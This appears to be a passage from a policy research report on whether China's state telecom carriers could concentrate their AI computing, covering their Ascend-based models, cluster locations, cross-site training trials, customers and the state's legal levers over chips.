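Besides selling chips, Huawei develops MindSpore, the software framework on which China Telecom trains its models, and has worked on the models themselves. Wang and colleagues thanked two Huawei teams for engineering help with TeleChat2. Seventeen of the TeleChat3 paper's 54 authors work at Huawei, including one of the five listed first. Xing 4 was a collaboration with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus.

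The reports do not separate China Telecom's contributions from Huawei's, but a chip maker is best placed to solve many of the difficult problems they describe, such as faulty operations, firmware and communication between chips. China Telecom provided the cluster, the data and the model, and its engineers clearly took part in the systems work. Still, it is hard to say that the company can train on Ascend chips independently. A government that wanted to use the carriers for a larger run would need Huawei's hardware and also its engineers, who have other customers to support.

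This dependence partly reflects the state of the software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running finished models on Ascend, found that the Ascend version of a popular serving program had only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that the supported features varied from release to release. A laboratory using Nvidia chips can rely on many more outside programmers who have already met the same problem.

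### The carriers' researchers and the private laboratories

China Telecom has built a lasting team. The TeleChat2 report has 38 authors, and the names of its six lead authors all appear again among the roughly 140 contributors to Xing 4, although that list includes people from Huawei and the university. DeepSeek's V3 report listed about 200 names, so China Telecom is not far behind in headcount. Members of its team also published papers at leading AI conferences in 2026.

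Headcount is a poor measure of skill, and on skill the comparison favors the private laboratories. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than TeleChat2 with half the computing. Part of its advantage came from later training on reasoning problems, and China Telecom's TeleChat2.5 narrowed the gap after more training. DeepSeek has also supplied many of the ideas that other developers now use. Xing 4 takes its main attention methods from DeepSeek and a way of reusing their results across layers from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Such borrowing is normal, and Moonshot's models also build on DeepSeek's design, but private laboratories have adopted far fewer ideas from TeleChat.

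Pay limits may make the difference hard to remove. SASAC controls central enterprises' total wage bills, so a carrier probably has less freedom than ByteDance to offer a researcher exceptionally high pay. The government could relax the limit for an important project, or assign researchers from universities and other state firms. Neither step would quickly produce a team that had trained several leading models together.

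The strongest point in the carriers' favor is their experience with Chinese hardware. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but had gone back to Nvidia chips for training after repeated technical problems. By then China Telecom had trained TeleChat2 on thousands of Ascends. Its engineers had learned to do what DeepSeek, a stronger laboratory, found difficult, though the two models may not have been equally hard to train.

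That lead is now shrinking. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that DeepSeek serves large numbers of users on newer Ascend chips and has published its own software for doing so. This is inference rather than training, but it requires detailed knowledge of the same hardware. Alibaba is training its next models on chips from T-Head, its chip design unit, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*.

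Other developers have trained models of about the same size on Chinese chips. iFlytek, a speech and AI company in which China Mobile has long held a stake of about 10%, released a model with 293 billion parameters in October 2026, a month before Xing4.1-Preview. It has 30 billion active parameters, nearly twice as many as China Telecom's. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) reported the company's claim that it had overcome a training bottleneck on domestic chips, and mentioned a Shenzhen research institute that had used Ascend 910Cs for the later stages of training on a large DeepSeek model. If Beijing wanted a large model trained on Chinese chips, it would therefore have several teams to choose from, and some of the best do not work for a carrier.

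## Whether scattered clusters can serve one training run

The carriers' largest known clusters each have 10,000 to 20,000 accelerators. The rest of their chips are in other buildings, often in other provinces. A training run much bigger than China Telecom's would need a larger cluster or a way to train one model across several sites.

### Where the chips are

China Mobile arranges its sites in tiers that it calls "4+N+31+X". These are 4 "hotspot areas", an unspecified number of central nodes, 31 provincial nodes and an unspecified number of edge nodes. Every provincial-level region therefore gets a node, regardless of demand. This layout suits a company with customers everywhere, but a company building for one large training run would not spread its sites this way.

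Two of China Mobile's sites are much bigger than an ordinary node. The center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, opened in April 2024 with about 20,000 accelerators and 6.7 EFLOPS, according to Yicai's *China Mobile Opens World's Biggest Super Computing Hub Run by Global Carrier*. In 2025, China Daily's *Region fast becoming magnet for major players in high-tech sectors* still called it the largest single center of its kind run by a telecom company. But only 85% of the center's chips were Chinese, so it has at least two types, and they may not all work together on one job.

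The other is in Harbin, where China Mobile's provincial subsidiary installed 18,000 accelerators. *China's largest AI computing center to be launched in Harbin* (2024) described them as the country's largest AI cluster built on domestic technology. A paper, *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice*, covers a single cluster of 18,432 Chinese accelerators, probably the same one given the similar count. Harbin is the best candidate for the largest confirmed cluster at any of the carriers.

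China Telecom reports four "heterogeneous" clusters of 10,000 GPUs each. If that means each cluster mixes several types of chip, none has 10,000 identical chips. The biggest job the company's engineers have described, the pre-training of Xing 4, used 8,192 identical chips. One of the four clusters may be in Shanghai. *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2024) describes an early project of this size there. *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* (Blackridge Research), a weak trade source, describes another site with Alibaba-designed chips.

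The four clusters would have a combined peak of 12.8 EFLOPS if they used only Ascend 910Bs, or about 32 EFLOPS with the newer 910Cs. That is 18% to 45% of the 70.8 EFLOPS that China Telecom owns, so more than half of its AI computing is probably outside them.

The company also has 16 data center campuses "at the 100MW level". At 1 kW per chip, 100 MW could run about 100,000 910Bs, so power probably does not limit cluster size there, although many of the halls would need new cooling. China Mobile plans even larger sites, and its chairman spoke of gigawatt-scale campuses in May 2026, according to Huanqiu's *夯实算力底座拓展智能应用 2026移动云大会助力AI产业高质量发展* (2026). Filling a tenth of one with accelerators would produce a site five times the size of the Hohhot site, which would do more to concentrate computing than any improvement in software.

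China Unicom says it has built "10,000-chip intelligent computing centres", but does not say how many, where they are, or which chips they use. Its largest confirmed cluster has about 10,000 chips, according to the company.

Other companies have put far more computing in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus Huawei owns in Hohhot has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. China Mobile's center in the same city has the peak speed of about 6,800 H100s, and all the AI chips that China Telecom owns are equivalent to about 72,000. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the equivalent of 123,000 at a private campus, also in Inner Mongolia, whose chips may belong to ByteDance. The largest site in the world, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million. These are estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI cautions that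 the buildings on a campus may not share a network.

### Why training chips need a fast network

With data parallelism, each copy of the model ends a step with its own gradient, a list of corrections with one number per parameter. The copies must average their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, points out that one slow group of chips therefore delays all the others.

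China Telecom's 115-billion-parameter TeleChat2 is a good example. At two bytes per number, its gradient takes up 230 GB. Each step covered about 6 million tokens on up to 6,144 chips:

work per step: 6 × 115 × 10^9 × 6 × 10^6 ≈ 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP

time per step: 4.1 × 10^18 ÷ (6,144 × 320 × 10^12 × 0.341) ≈ 6 seconds

Inside a cluster, thousands of links share the exchange of gradients. Each chip training TeleChat2 held only a sixty-fourth of the model, and so had about 3.6 GB of gradients to average. That would take about a tenth of a second at the 35 GB per second that the 18,432-chip cluster reached.

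If half of the copies are in another city, the two sites have to send each other 230 GB every six seconds, even if each site first adds up its own gradients. A single 400-gigabit channel, the kind China Unicom uses between its main hubs, carries 50 GB per second, so the transfer would take 4.6 seconds. Unless the chips can do other work during the transfer, each step takes almost twice as long.

More channels solve that problem, but they do not shorten the delay before a message arrives. China Mobile reports an average latency of just under 12 milliseconds between its nodes. That delay hardly matters for one exchange every six seconds, but it matters a great deal for tensor parallelism, which typically needs four exchanges per layer for every piece of text. A model with 96 layers needs 384 exchanges, and at 12 milliseconds each the chips would wait more than four seconds for each piece. Engineers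 therefore keep tensor parallelism inside one server or a small group of servers. Only data parallelism and pipeline parallelism, which need fewer exchanges, are realistic between cities.

### Trials across two sites

A team from China Telecom and Huawei tested large language model training on 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 km apart. They modified the algorithm for exchanging gradients, adjusted how much traffic each server sent, and gave priority to the most urgent data. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the long link reduced performance by only 3%.

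A second trial used a model with 177 billion parameters, again on 1,024 GPUs, over 500 km of fiber. It reached 97–99% of the performance of a single data center, according to the trade article *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The two sites, in Beijing and neighboring Tianjin, are less than 100 km apart, so the engineers looped the fiber to reach 500 km. This produced a real signal delay of about 2.5 milliseconds each way, but the trial did not show that the company can run a job between sites as far apart as Shanghai and Gansu.

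The connection in that trial carried 3.2 terabits per second, one thirty-second of the capacity on the computing side. At the same ratio, 40,000 chips would need about 125 terabits per second. China Telecom recently sent 40 terabits per second through one experimental 100-km fiber, so four such fibers would be enough. Better software might reduce the requirement, since the data two sites must exchange depends more on model size than on the number of chips. A company that owns a national fiber network could probably afford the link.

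Scale is the greater uncertainty. The trials used one-eighth as many chips as China Telecom's largest single-site runs, and they measured speed, not the quality of a finished model. Larger jobs also fail more often, and a fault at either site stops both. Still, Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers with ordinary synchronization at every step. Google had designed both the chips and the network, an advantage China Telecom could match only with a lot of help from Huawei.

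China Unicom makes a bolder claim, that it has carried out "cross-region mixed training and inference on heterogeneous GPUs" in large-scale production, but it does not give the number of chips, the distance between sites, the model or the speed. The phrase could mean that one training run used different chips in different regions. It could also mean that a shared pool of sites handles both training and inference, with each job running at a single site, which is much easier. On the first reading, China Unicom would have had to balance chips of different speeds and keep their rounding errors from harming the model, a problem that took China Telecom's engineers a good deal of work even inside one cluster. Without details, the claim is weak evidence that China Unicom can join its clusters for a single training run.

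### Training with fewer exchanges

Another approach is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google's researchers, each site starts with the same parameters and trains alone for H steps on its own text. It then measures how far its parameters have moved:

change at one site = parameters at the start of the round − parameters after H steps

The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Total traffic falls by a factor of about H. For TeleChat2, exchanging changes every 100 steps would mean sending 230 GB about every ten minutes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit line could handle.

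Models trained separately at different sites diverge, so their average is a less reliable guide than a gradient the sites compute together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as a tradeoff of the method. The loss in quality seems modest in small experiments. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token (lower is better). With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 in ordinary training, 35.4 when the machines synchronized every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they synchronized every 512 steps. With four machines, synchronizing every 128 steps gave slightly lower perplexity than ordinary training.

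Volunteers have since trained much larger models over the public internet. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Its training progress stayed close to that of a reference run at a single site. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as similarly sized models trained on centralized clusters. Training used roughly 1.1 trillion tokens and about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a fifteenth of the compute used for TeleChat2-115B and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

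The gap probably comes more from the projects' budgets and home internet connections than from a limit of the method. The carriers have better lines and more chips. But using low-communication training on a run hundreds of times larger would be risky, because small quality losses might grow with the size of the run or the number of sites.

Google's newer version also deals with failures. Its sites don't wait for one another, and a central program combines updates from those that are ready, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. In a simulation of 300,000 chips, each failing once a year on average, a single synchronized system spent 80% of its time on useful work, compared with 98% for sixteen independent groups. The actual training experiments used only about a thousand chips.

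Chinese researchers are working on similar systems. In *Di-PS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present one for clusters with different hardware that do not wait for each other. Many of them work at a national laboratory of the military's National University of Defense Technology, and others at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. None works for a carrier, but Beijing could presumably enlist them.

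### What the scheduling platforms do

Each carrier has software that tracks computing capacity at many sites. China Telecom's is Xirang, China Mobile's is the Computing Network Brain and China Unicom's is Xingluo. These platforms work roughly like a booking system. Sites report which chips they have and how many are free, and a customer requests, say, 64 chips of a certain type for a week. The platform chooses a site, sends the data and software there and starts the job. The job then normally runs within that site.

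Scheduling jobs across sites does not combine the sites into one machine. A platform might find 4,000 idle chips in each of five cities, but a customer who needs 20,000 for one training run can use them only if the training program can work across all five. The 16 scheduling algorithms in Xirang 2.0 may find a better place for a job or a better route for its data, but a run split across sites still has to exchange gradients between them.

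Xirang has done slightly more than book computing capacity. In the 500-km trial, it also divided the model among the chips, located faults within seconds and resumed the job from saved states within minutes. Both sites were part of a planned experiment, however, and it is unclear whether ordinary Xirang customers can request this.

Even plain scheduling would help a government that wanted to gather computing power, because it would first need a list of which chips are where and who is using them. The platform could also stop sending new jobs to a chosen site, which would gradually empty as old jobs finished and leases ran out. That would be slower than evicting customers but would cause much less trouble.

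### China Mobile's Office of Computing Power

Whoever runs the scheduling software still needs authority over the chips. At China Mobile, provincial subsidiaries seem to have held much of this authority. The Heilongjiang subsidiary, for example, built the Harbin cluster. A provincial manager who has found customers for a site has little reason to give it up for someone else's project.

In the first half of 2026, China Mobile set up the Office of Computing Power to change how it manages these resources. The office is responsible for "unified planning, extensive development, centralized scheduling and integrated operations". At the same time, the company redefined the role of its cloud subsidiary and finished installing the Computing Network Brain at national, hub and regional levels. A national office with a view of every level could, in principle, reserve a large site for one purpose without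 negotiating with each province.

China Mobile's new Token Office handles the products, pricing and compliance of token services. Caixin's *China Mobile Sets Up Token Office to Scale AI Services* (2026) cites a company source who described it as a move from pilot programs to group-level coordination. The office suggests a commercial motive for managing chips nationally, since a company that sells the same service nationwide has good reason to do so. It is not publicly known whether the Office of Computing Power can overrule a province's existing commitments.

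China Telecom's public statements suggest that central allocation is less advanced there. The company says it has improved "coordination" between its provincial companies and its specialist subsidiaries, which sounds as if they negotiate more than they take orders from headquarters.

### Three hypothetical runs

To show how much joining the clusters would be worth, the table gives the work that China Telecom could do in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 34% MFU, about what its engineers measured for TeleChat2. The first two cases assume a peak of 320 TFLOPS per chip. The last two columns use Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

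| Chips in the run | Work in 90 days (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 in one cluster | 7 × 10^24 | 1.4% | about 18 years |
| 40,000, all four clusters joined | 3.4 × 10^25 | 7% | about 3.6 years |
| All 70.8 EFLOPS that it owns | 1.9 × 10^26 | 37% | about 8 months |

Only the first case, which would produce a model on the scale of TeleChat2-115B, is close to something China Telecom has done. China Mobile's 18,000 chips in Harbin could do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time without being linked to another cluster, if they were all free and equally efficient. That is slightly more compute than Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra.

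The second case comes close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. It assumes that China Telecom can join four mixed clusters, but the company's published trials have joined only two sites, with 1,024 chips in total. The 3% loss in those trials would hardly change the result, but nobody outside the company can know whether the loss would stay at 3% at this larger scale.

The third case is much less realistic. Every customer would have to leave, and the run would combine old and new chips of many types at sites of every size. There is also a limit on how much text a model can usefully process in each training step. 70.8 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 221,000 chips running at 910B speed, enough for some 3,450 copies of TeleChat2-115B at 64 chips each. But each of that model's training steps contained only 768 sequences of text, so most of the copies would have nothing to process. A much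 larger model would spread each copy over more chips, and DiLoCo might allow more text per round, but either would be a substantial change.

Even the third case falls short of Grok 4, which is no longer close to the largest model. Failed runs and preliminary experiments would widen the shortfall.

### Work that scattered sites do well

These comparisons make the fleet look weaker than it is, because training from scratch is the hardest job to divide. *China Mobile unveils western token center in Gansu* (China Daily, 2026) describes the company's new center in Qingyang, Gansu, as its first large token center in the west. The center can serve customers on the coast without much difficulty, because an extra 12 milliseconds is barely noticeable when a model takes several seconds to write an answer.

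Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites. A central cluster updates the model and sends copies to other sites, where they attempt mathematics or programming problems. The sites send back the attempts with their scores, which the central cluster uses for the next update. A model of Xing 4's size, with 285 billion parameters, takes up about 570 GB, which one 400-gigabit channel could deliver in under 12 seconds. The attempts are text, so they take up very little space. The main difficulty is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which is tolerable within limits.

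Scattered clusters become more useful as developers put a larger share of their computing into reinforcement learning. xAI indicated at Grok 4's launch that it had used about as much computing for this stage as for pre-training. If so, reinforcement learning made up about half of the total, and a scattered fleet could have done a good part of that half. Pre-training, at roughly 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would still have required about 36 times the computing that China Telecom's 8,192 chips could do in 90 days.

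Generating training data is easier still, because the sites do not need to communicate during the work. About 4.2 EFLOPS of China Telecom's own capacity may be idle at any time, much of it probably in small pieces. Xing 4 needs about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If the idle chips put a tenth of their peak speed to useful work, which is only an assumption, they could write:

4.2 × 10^18 × 0.1 ÷ (3.4 × 10^10) ≈ 12 million tokens per second

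That is about a trillion tokens a day, so in ten days the chips could produce as much text as China Telecom used to train TeleChat2. Much of it might be useless, depending on the quality of the model and the checks on its output. The same chips could instead run about 250,000 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens per second, though they could run far fewer if the agents had to read long documents. A government that wanted to run many copies of an existing model, rather than train a new one, could use the carriers' sites almost as they are.

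## Who uses the carriers' computing

China Mobile and China Telecom report that more than 90% of their AI computing is in use, so a large new project would have to take chips from existing users. Those users are the carriers' own model teams, other central enterprises, government bodies and national laboratories, private AI companies, and the public. The carriers do not publish how much computing each group uses.

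Revenue is a poor guide to who uses the carriers' computing. China Mobile earned RMB5.3 billion from intelligent computing in the first half of 2026 on an average capacity of about 103 EFLOPS, or roughly RMB3.80 an hour per Ascend 910B-equivalent chip. That average includes chips China Mobile uses itself as well as those customers pay for, so it could reflect low rents, heavy internal use or both. China Mobile's AI data center revenue rose by 486% and China Telecom reported a 95% rise in intelligent computing revenue, but neither company gave the amounts behind these increases.

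### The carriers' own teams

A training run like the one for China Telecom's Xing 4 ends after weeks or months, and the team can then use the chips for experiments, further training or serving the finished model.

The carriers also use AI to run their own businesses, where no outside contract protects the work. China Telecom has 12 kinds of "digital employees", or software agents, and claims that its internal use of AI has saved more than RMB1.4 billion. China Mobile has put its Jiutian research institute and Jiutian company into a new Department of Digital Intelligence, which both does research and runs internal systems.

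### Central enterprises and their industry models

SASAC's first 40 "strategic high-value" applications are mostly industrial tools, and some need very little computing. The train maker CRRC used to spend days on a supercomputer simulating airflow around a train. According to Economic Daily, its new model does this in 10 seconds on one GPU. The table also lists two larger industry models, from State Grid and China National Petroleum (CNPC).

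| Company | Use | Computing | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRC | train aerodynamics | one GPU to run | own, trained on 20 years of company data |
| China Railway Construction | tunnelling | own AI computing center | not named |
| Sinopharm | mRNA vaccine design | own cloud | not named |
| State Grid | Guangming, for the power system | not named | developed with Baidu and Alibaba |
| CNPC | Kunlun, for oil and gas | not named; China Mobile is a partner | developed with Huawei and iFlytek |

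Kunlun is the only one of these models with a clear link to a carrier. CNPC began developing it in 2024 with China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek, and had a 300-billion-parameter version within a year. China Mobile presumably supplied computing and networks, though its Jiutian team may also have helped with the model. State Grid released Guangming in December 2024, and Chinese reports named two private companies as the main partners.

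CNPC has long owned supercomputers for processing seismic surveys, and State Grid has its own data centers. There is little public evidence that either company owns a ten-thousand-card AI cluster, and adapting an existing model does not require one. Suppose an engineering team takes a finished model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on 100 billion tokens of company documents:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 100 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

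A thousand 910Bs at an MFU of 30% would finish this in about five days.

Central enterprises are adding hardware quickly. Zhang Yuzhuo, then SASAC's chairman, said the scale of their AI computing had expanded 17 times in two years (Ren 2026, *Central SOEs make strides in AI and quantum tech*). That figure presumably includes the carriers, so it is hard to tell how much the other enterprises have built. Companies that build their own centers have less need to rent from a carrier, and their chips end up in smaller groups.

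### Government customers and Pengcheng Cloud Brain

The carriers' cloud services have mainly served government bodies and state-owned companies, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. China Mobile runs a medical imaging cloud for nearly 1,900 hospitals, and China Telecom is building city platforms in 30 cities. Much of this work probably runs on ordinary servers, so displacing it would free few accelerators while disrupting public services.

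The most important research tie is with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen that has its own AI supercomputers, called Pengcheng Cloud Brain. The second, which opened in 2020, had 4,096 early Ascend chips and a peak of about 1 EFLOPS. Huawei and the laboratory used part of it in 2021 to train PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model. The laboratory planned a successor supercomputer of about 16 EFLOPS, nearly a quarter of what China Telecom owned in mid-2026.

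China Telecom says it "participated" in a project to build and commercialise the Cloud Brain's computing system, which won a First Prize in the 2025 national science awards. The company does not say what it did. It may have worked on networks or scheduling, since the laboratory also leads an effort to link computing centers across the country. Its participation does not imply that the laboratory uses China Telecom's chips or that China Telecom controls the chips the laboratory has.

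For a government planning a research project, the laboratory has some advantages over a carrier. It has no outside shareholders and no paying customers to displace, and its staff already train large models on Chinese chips. The carriers could add capacity later, particularly for work that does not need one large cluster.

### Evidence of military and security use

China Telecom openly sells AI for domestic security and local administration. Its video system, Security Smart Eye, covers more than 20,000 "governance institutions", and its products for local governments include AI for fire prevention and market supervision. Analysing video takes many small machines near the cameras, so these sales are weak evidence of who uses the large clusters.

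Claims of military use often rely on American government lists. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of "Chinese military companies" to 188 entities, including China Mobile and China Telecom (Jamison, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026). To qualify, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and be either tied to China's armed forces or a "military-civil fusion contributor" to its defense industry, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). The law's definition of a contributor includes companies affiliated with MIIT, the carriers' regulator, so a carrier could qualify even if the military had never used its accelerators.

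The Pentagon's list does not set the carriers apart from private companies either, since it also includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Avcıoğlu 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*). Some listings have rested on thin evidence. In 2021 an American judge blocked restrictions on the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the list. The Pentagon's evidence had included a state award to Xiaomi's founder.

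American telecom regulators revoked the operating rights of China Telecom's US subsidiary in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022, arguing that Beijing could force the companies to cooperate with it. Their argument concerned the state's power over the carriers, which is relevant to consolidation, but it is not evidence that the military uses the carriers' AI computing.

China Telecom has a more direct connection through its research with the Harbin Institute of Technology, whose Shenzhen campus helped develop Xing 4. The university does a lot of defense research, and the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it in 2020, alleging that it had sought American goods for military programs. The collaboration gives people at the university experience with China Telecom's training system, but it does not establish that they use the system for military work. A military purchase order for a carrier's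 accelerators or a weapons researcher's paper that named a carrier's cluster would be much stronger evidence.

### Private laboratories mostly use other machines

The best-known private laboratories seem to do little of their main work on the carriers' chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 runs on Alibaba Cloud's new machines, which customers can rent in units of 64 closely connected accelerators, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026). Alibaba is a major investor in Moonshot. DeepSeek has been hiring people to build and run its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026).

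ByteDance builds and rents computing capacity. *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China* (Chen) describes a site that ByteDance was building in Datong, Shanxi province. *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that ByteDance had also ordered about 500 MW of capacity from Vnet, a data center company. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimates for Vnet's Ulanqab campus, 500 MW would support the equivalent of about 278,000 H100s, nearly four times what China Telecom owns, but some of the power may go to ordinary servers.

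A state-owned group from Shandong province bought a large stake in Vnet in 2023, so ByteDance can rent from a partly state-owned company that isn't a carrier.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent run their own large clusters. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* puts Alibaba's spending on cloud and AI hardware at more than RMB38 billion in a single quarter. China Mobile plans to spend about that much on computing in all of 2026.

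There is only weak evidence for reports suggesting that DeepSeek depends on China Mobile. Data Center Map's *China Mobile Hohhot*, a directory entry, lists DeepSeek as a tenant of the carrier's largest center. The listing may come from a misreading of news in early 2025 that the center had begun to offer DeepSeek's models. China Daily's *Hohhot's three intelligent computing centers deploy DeepSeek* (2025) described that center and two others as equipped to provide DeepSeek with computing, which could be read to mean that DeepSeek leases capacity there. But DeepSeek's models are open for anyone to download, so a center can run them without having DeepSeek as a customer.

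Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press report that code in DeepSeek's login page was connected to China Mobile's infrastructure and could send some users' login details to China Mobile. That raises a privacy concern, but checking logins takes almost no computing, and the connection doesn't show where DeepSeek trains its models.

Smaller developers have more reason to rent from carriers. Zhipu and MiniMax raised their prices in 2026 because demand was strong and computing was limited, according to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). They may well rent some capacity from carriers, but there is no good evidence of a large training contract between a carrier and a leading private laboratory.

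The carriers have also sought chips from private companies. In 2024 The Information reported that China Telecom had tried to rent Nvidia chips located in the United States, as ByteDance was already doing through Oracle.

### Selling access to other companies' models

The carriers sell AI to the public and small businesses by the token. A customer sends a request to the carrier's platform, which picks a model, returns the answer and counts the tokens. In May 2026 China Telecom began trial plans at RMB9.9 a month for 10 million tokens, according to *Telecom giants launch AI token services* (Cheng, 2026). China Mobile, in a partnership with Tencent, offered 400,000 tokens for RMB1. That is RMB2.50 per million tokens, compared with about RMB1 under China Telecom's plan.

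China Telecom's TokenHub offers 142 models, China Unicom's platform over 200 and China Mobile's MoMA over 300. Most of the models come from outside developers. Those on MoMA include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Zhipu's GLM. The totals probably include several versions of the same model, and many models are likely available on all three platforms.

The number of models the carriers offer is also a poor guide to how much computing they provide. All three added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services in early 2025, according to an industry ministry notice that the South China Morning Post reported. They could host these models on their own chips because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the parameters needed to run a model. ByteDance keeps the weights of its leading Doubao models private, so when a carrier offers those models, ByteDance's own servers probably answer many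 of the requests, with the carrier acting as a reseller.

Cheap plans could nevertheless tie up a lot of chips. Suppose 10 million people bought China Telecom's RMB9.9 plan, used their whole allowance, and chose a model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V3:

10^7 customers × 10^7 tokens = 10^14 tokens a month

10^14 × 2 × 37 × 10^9 = 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP a month

That is slightly more computing each month than China Telecom used to pre-train TeleChat2-115B. If the chips did useful work at a tenth of their peak speed, the service would need about 29 EFLOPS, or 40% of what the company owns. The service would bring in only RMB99 million a month. China Telecom must expect most customers to use much less than their allowance or to choose smaller models.

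China Mobile says MoMA already cuts computing use by more than half because it sends each request to a suitable model, presumably a small one for easy questions. The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to check the figure.

Private companies still handle much more of this traffic. Cheng gives China's total as 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion by March 2026. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were processing over 50 trillion a day, which would be about half the national total if both figures count tokens the same way.

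### What reassigning the chips would involve

How quickly a carrier could free its chips depends on what its customers have bought. The table lists the likely arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

| Present use | What protects the user | How the carrier could free the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier's own training and internal services | management priorities | save the work and stop it |
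| Short rentals and token services | brief notice periods and service promises | refuse new jobs; move requests to other sites |
| Long lease of a cluster | a contract, perhaps for several years | wait, buy out the customer or break the contract |
| Customer's chips in a carrier's building | the customer's ownership | buy them or have the state requisition them |
| Partner's cluster on a scheduling platform | the partner's ownership | persuade the partner |

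Even after the users left, engineers would have to move customers' data, test the chips and perhaps rewire the network for one large job. In September 2026 MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The state could use this monitoring to find a suitable cluster, but the cluster's existing leases would still be in force.

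A carrier could afford to compensate a customer. At China Mobile's average of RMB3.80 per chip-hour, a year's revenue from 20,000 chips is about RMB0.67 billion, less than 1% of the company's profit for the first half of 2026. Compensation could be several times higher if the customer had to delay a product or could not find other chips. A carrier could still pay that, but finding the customer replacement chips would be harder.

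Chinese law gives the state several ways to override contracts and property rights. The Civil Code lets the authorities requisition property for urgent needs such as disaster relief, but they must later return it and pay compensation. It also lets the state issue mandatory orders, which companies must sign contracts to fulfil. The law on national defense mobilization grants wider requisition powers, but only after the state has ordered mobilization. Telecom rules let the industry ministry take over carriers' facilities in an emergency to keep important communications running. None of the emergency powers is well suited to training an AI model in peacetime.

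Beijing would probably not need them for chips that a carrier owns. In 2017 Premier Li Keqiang told the carriers to abolish domestic roaming charges within the year, and in 2018 he told them to cut mobile data prices by at least 30%. They complied, although it cost them revenue. An instruction to give one AI project priority would cost their shareholders much less. It would be more awkward for the carriers' customers, many of whom are government bodies or state companies that SASAC has been telling to use more AI.

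### Whether hosting gives the state a hold

A company that houses an AI lab's machines can cut the power, refuse to renew a lease or copy a model from the disks in its building. Zhipu and MiniMax would be more exposed to such pressure than Alibaba, because they are short of computing and have fewer alternatives.

The carriers probably have more influence over private AI companies through their networks than through their chips. Alibaba can put accelerators in its own data centers, but most of its users reach them over a carrier's lines. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Goldman Sachs* (2025) reported an estimate that data centers and connectivity account for up to 60% of costs at some companies that rent out cloud infrastructure. The carriers own both data centers and networks, which gives them a price advantage and gives the state a way to interfere with an AI service wherever its chips are.

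Hosting adds only modestly to the power Beijing already has over private companies through regulation and informal pressure. A laboratory threatened with eviction could move its model quickly. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB at one byte per parameter, and a 10-gigabit line can transfer that in about 13 minutes. The laboratory would have much more trouble finding thousands of chips elsewhere. The state would gain little by secretly copying models from DeepSeek or any other laboratory that publishes its weights.

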